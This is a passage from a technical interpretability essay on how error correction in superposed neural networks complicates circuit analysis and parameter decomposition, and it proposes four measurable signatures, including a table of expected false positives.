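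Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38. In a random sample, the total harm from harmful weights was about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. But nearly half of the sampled weights helped on average, which is far more weights than the model has parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's circuits.

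Error correction complicates the question in a way that none of these studies tested. If a later layer removes the effect of an interference weight, deleting that weight alone changes nothing, and a researcher can safely ignore it while the correction works. But the weights that perform the correction should be classified differently under the two definitions. Removing them raises the loss, so they are real under the removal test. A network without superposition would have nothing to correct, so they would be interference under the comparison with ideal weights. A researcher who used that comparison to clean up a circuit would therefore delete the weights that correct errors as well as those that cause them.

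Another option is to train models without most of these weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained models in which nearly all weights are zero and found circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. But these models may have less interference to correct, so their circuits may not show how an ordinary model handles errors.

### Parameter decomposition

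Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components so that only a few are needed for any one input. It is also a prediction, not a finding, that error correction could lead this method to divide one circuit into several. In the five-neuron example, any four neurons are enough, so there are five equally good minimal circuits. A method that searches for the fewest necessary parts might return a different circuit on each run, or treat each copy as a separate mechanism.

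Researchers usually check such a method by applying it to a network with a known solution. Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, recovered the right mechanisms in toy networks, some of which had features in superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that no one has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate a circuit from a known amount of interference. The method also assumes that the weights of different mechanisms add up. Olah and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 serves both features, but adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4.

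Tests against known solutions can also mislead. One of Braun and colleagues' test networks, the compressed-computation network, appeared to use superposition, but this turned out to depend on a leak through the residual connection. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a safer test, taking its reference values directly from a toy network's weights. It checked whether SAEs recover accurate feature counts in networks that compress 20 features into five neurons, but those networks have no correcting layer. Hänni and colleagues' construction would make a good next test, because its features, copies and corrections are all known.

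### Four signatures to look for

The theory predicts several patterns that researchers could look for in a trained network. Each pattern could have other causes, so a convincing case for error correction would need more than one of them.

#### The same features with less interference

A correcting layer should return the features it receives with smaller errors. To test for this, a researcher could choose features that are easy to check in the text, such as its language, and fit read-offs for them before and after the layer. The read-off error should shrink relative to the gap between the values for "present" and "absent". The error can't fall below about √(k/d), because storing the features again adds that much new interference.

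One control is the test from the previous section, in which the layer must also preserve the difference between two texts. A second control is to compare the layer with an untrained one.

Overlap between feature directions can be useful. If two features often occur together, a network can overlap their directions so that each strengthens the other's readout. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference. It needs no correction, but a measure based only on the angles between directions would count it as error. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) combines the directions with statistics on how features activate, which should help distinguish helpful overlap from harmful overlap.

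The closest example is the network that removes noise from a list of features, but it was trained to do that. Chen and colleagues measured how blocks in language models counteract rounding errors, but not whether the blocks preserve individual features.

#### A step-like response

To test for error correction, the researcher increases one feature from zero to beyond its usual strength, keeps the rest of the activation fixed, and measures the *same* feature after the layer. If the layer corrects errors, the response should be almost zero at first, then rise steeply. If the feature has only two values, the response should level off again near full strength.

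Changes of the same size along mixtures of features and along random directions serve as controls. Measuring activations also helps, because output probabilities level off near 0 and 1 even without error correction. Even a clear step could come from an ordinary decision rather than error correction. A layer that computes whether to answer in French also applies a threshold, but it produces a new feature instead of restoring the old one.

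Researchers have tried parts of this test. The experiments on plateaus and exponents found nonlinear responses, but they measured the whole state at a late layer. Ahmad and colleagues changed one signal and found mostly linear responses, which is evidence against correction of that signal.

#### Copies with small overlaps

Small trained networks do learn such copies, but weight decay can also produce them, so copies alone are weak evidence of error correction. Removing them one by one is a better test. If the network reads five copied neurons linearly, removing each one removes a fifth of the original signal. If it corrects errors, the output should hold steady at first and then collapse, as in the table above.

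The control is to remove equally active neurons that don't belong to the feature's codeword. No one appears to have done the full test on a language model. Doing so would first require a reliable list of each feature's neurons.

#### False positives that rise with the number of active features

More active features cause more interference, so absent features should more often look present. Error correction should change the shape of the curve that relates false positives to the number of active features. Suppose a 1,024-dimensional vector stores features in random directions, with k features active at a value of 1 and 10,000 absent. Without correction, the values read off for absent features have a standard deviation of about √(k/1,024), and each value above 0.5 counts as a false positive.

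We now add a second layer. Without correction, we assume it keeps the old errors and adds independent ones of the same size. With correction, it sets every read-off above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0, then stores the result in new random directions. The table gives the expected number of false positives, ignoring how many neurons the correction would take.

| Active features | After layer 1 | After layer 2, no correction | After layer 2, with correction |
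|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.00015 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 23 | 0.7 |
| 32 | 23 | 230 | 180 |
| 64 | 230 | 790 | 1,900 |

With 16 active features, correction reduces the false positives after the second layer from 23 to 0.7. With 64, it makes the errors worse, because the correcting step raises about 230 false features to full strength and these interfere with everything else. Going from 16 to 32 active features multiplies the errors by about 10 without correction and by about 260 with it. Since errors rise in both cases, a rise by itself shows only that features interfere. The sign of correction is that errors in a later layer stay low up to some number of active features and then rise abruptly.

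In a language model, a researcher could test read-offs for whether particular words have appeared, varying the number of different words while keeping the text length fixed and the length of the activation vector about the same. Without these controls, the curve could have another cause, such as the changes in text length that explained one head's original error curve in *The Anxiety of Influence*. That study did not test whether later layers removed the errors. A text about dogs may also activate a related feature such as "wolf" for good reason, and counting that as a false positive would exaggerate the interference.
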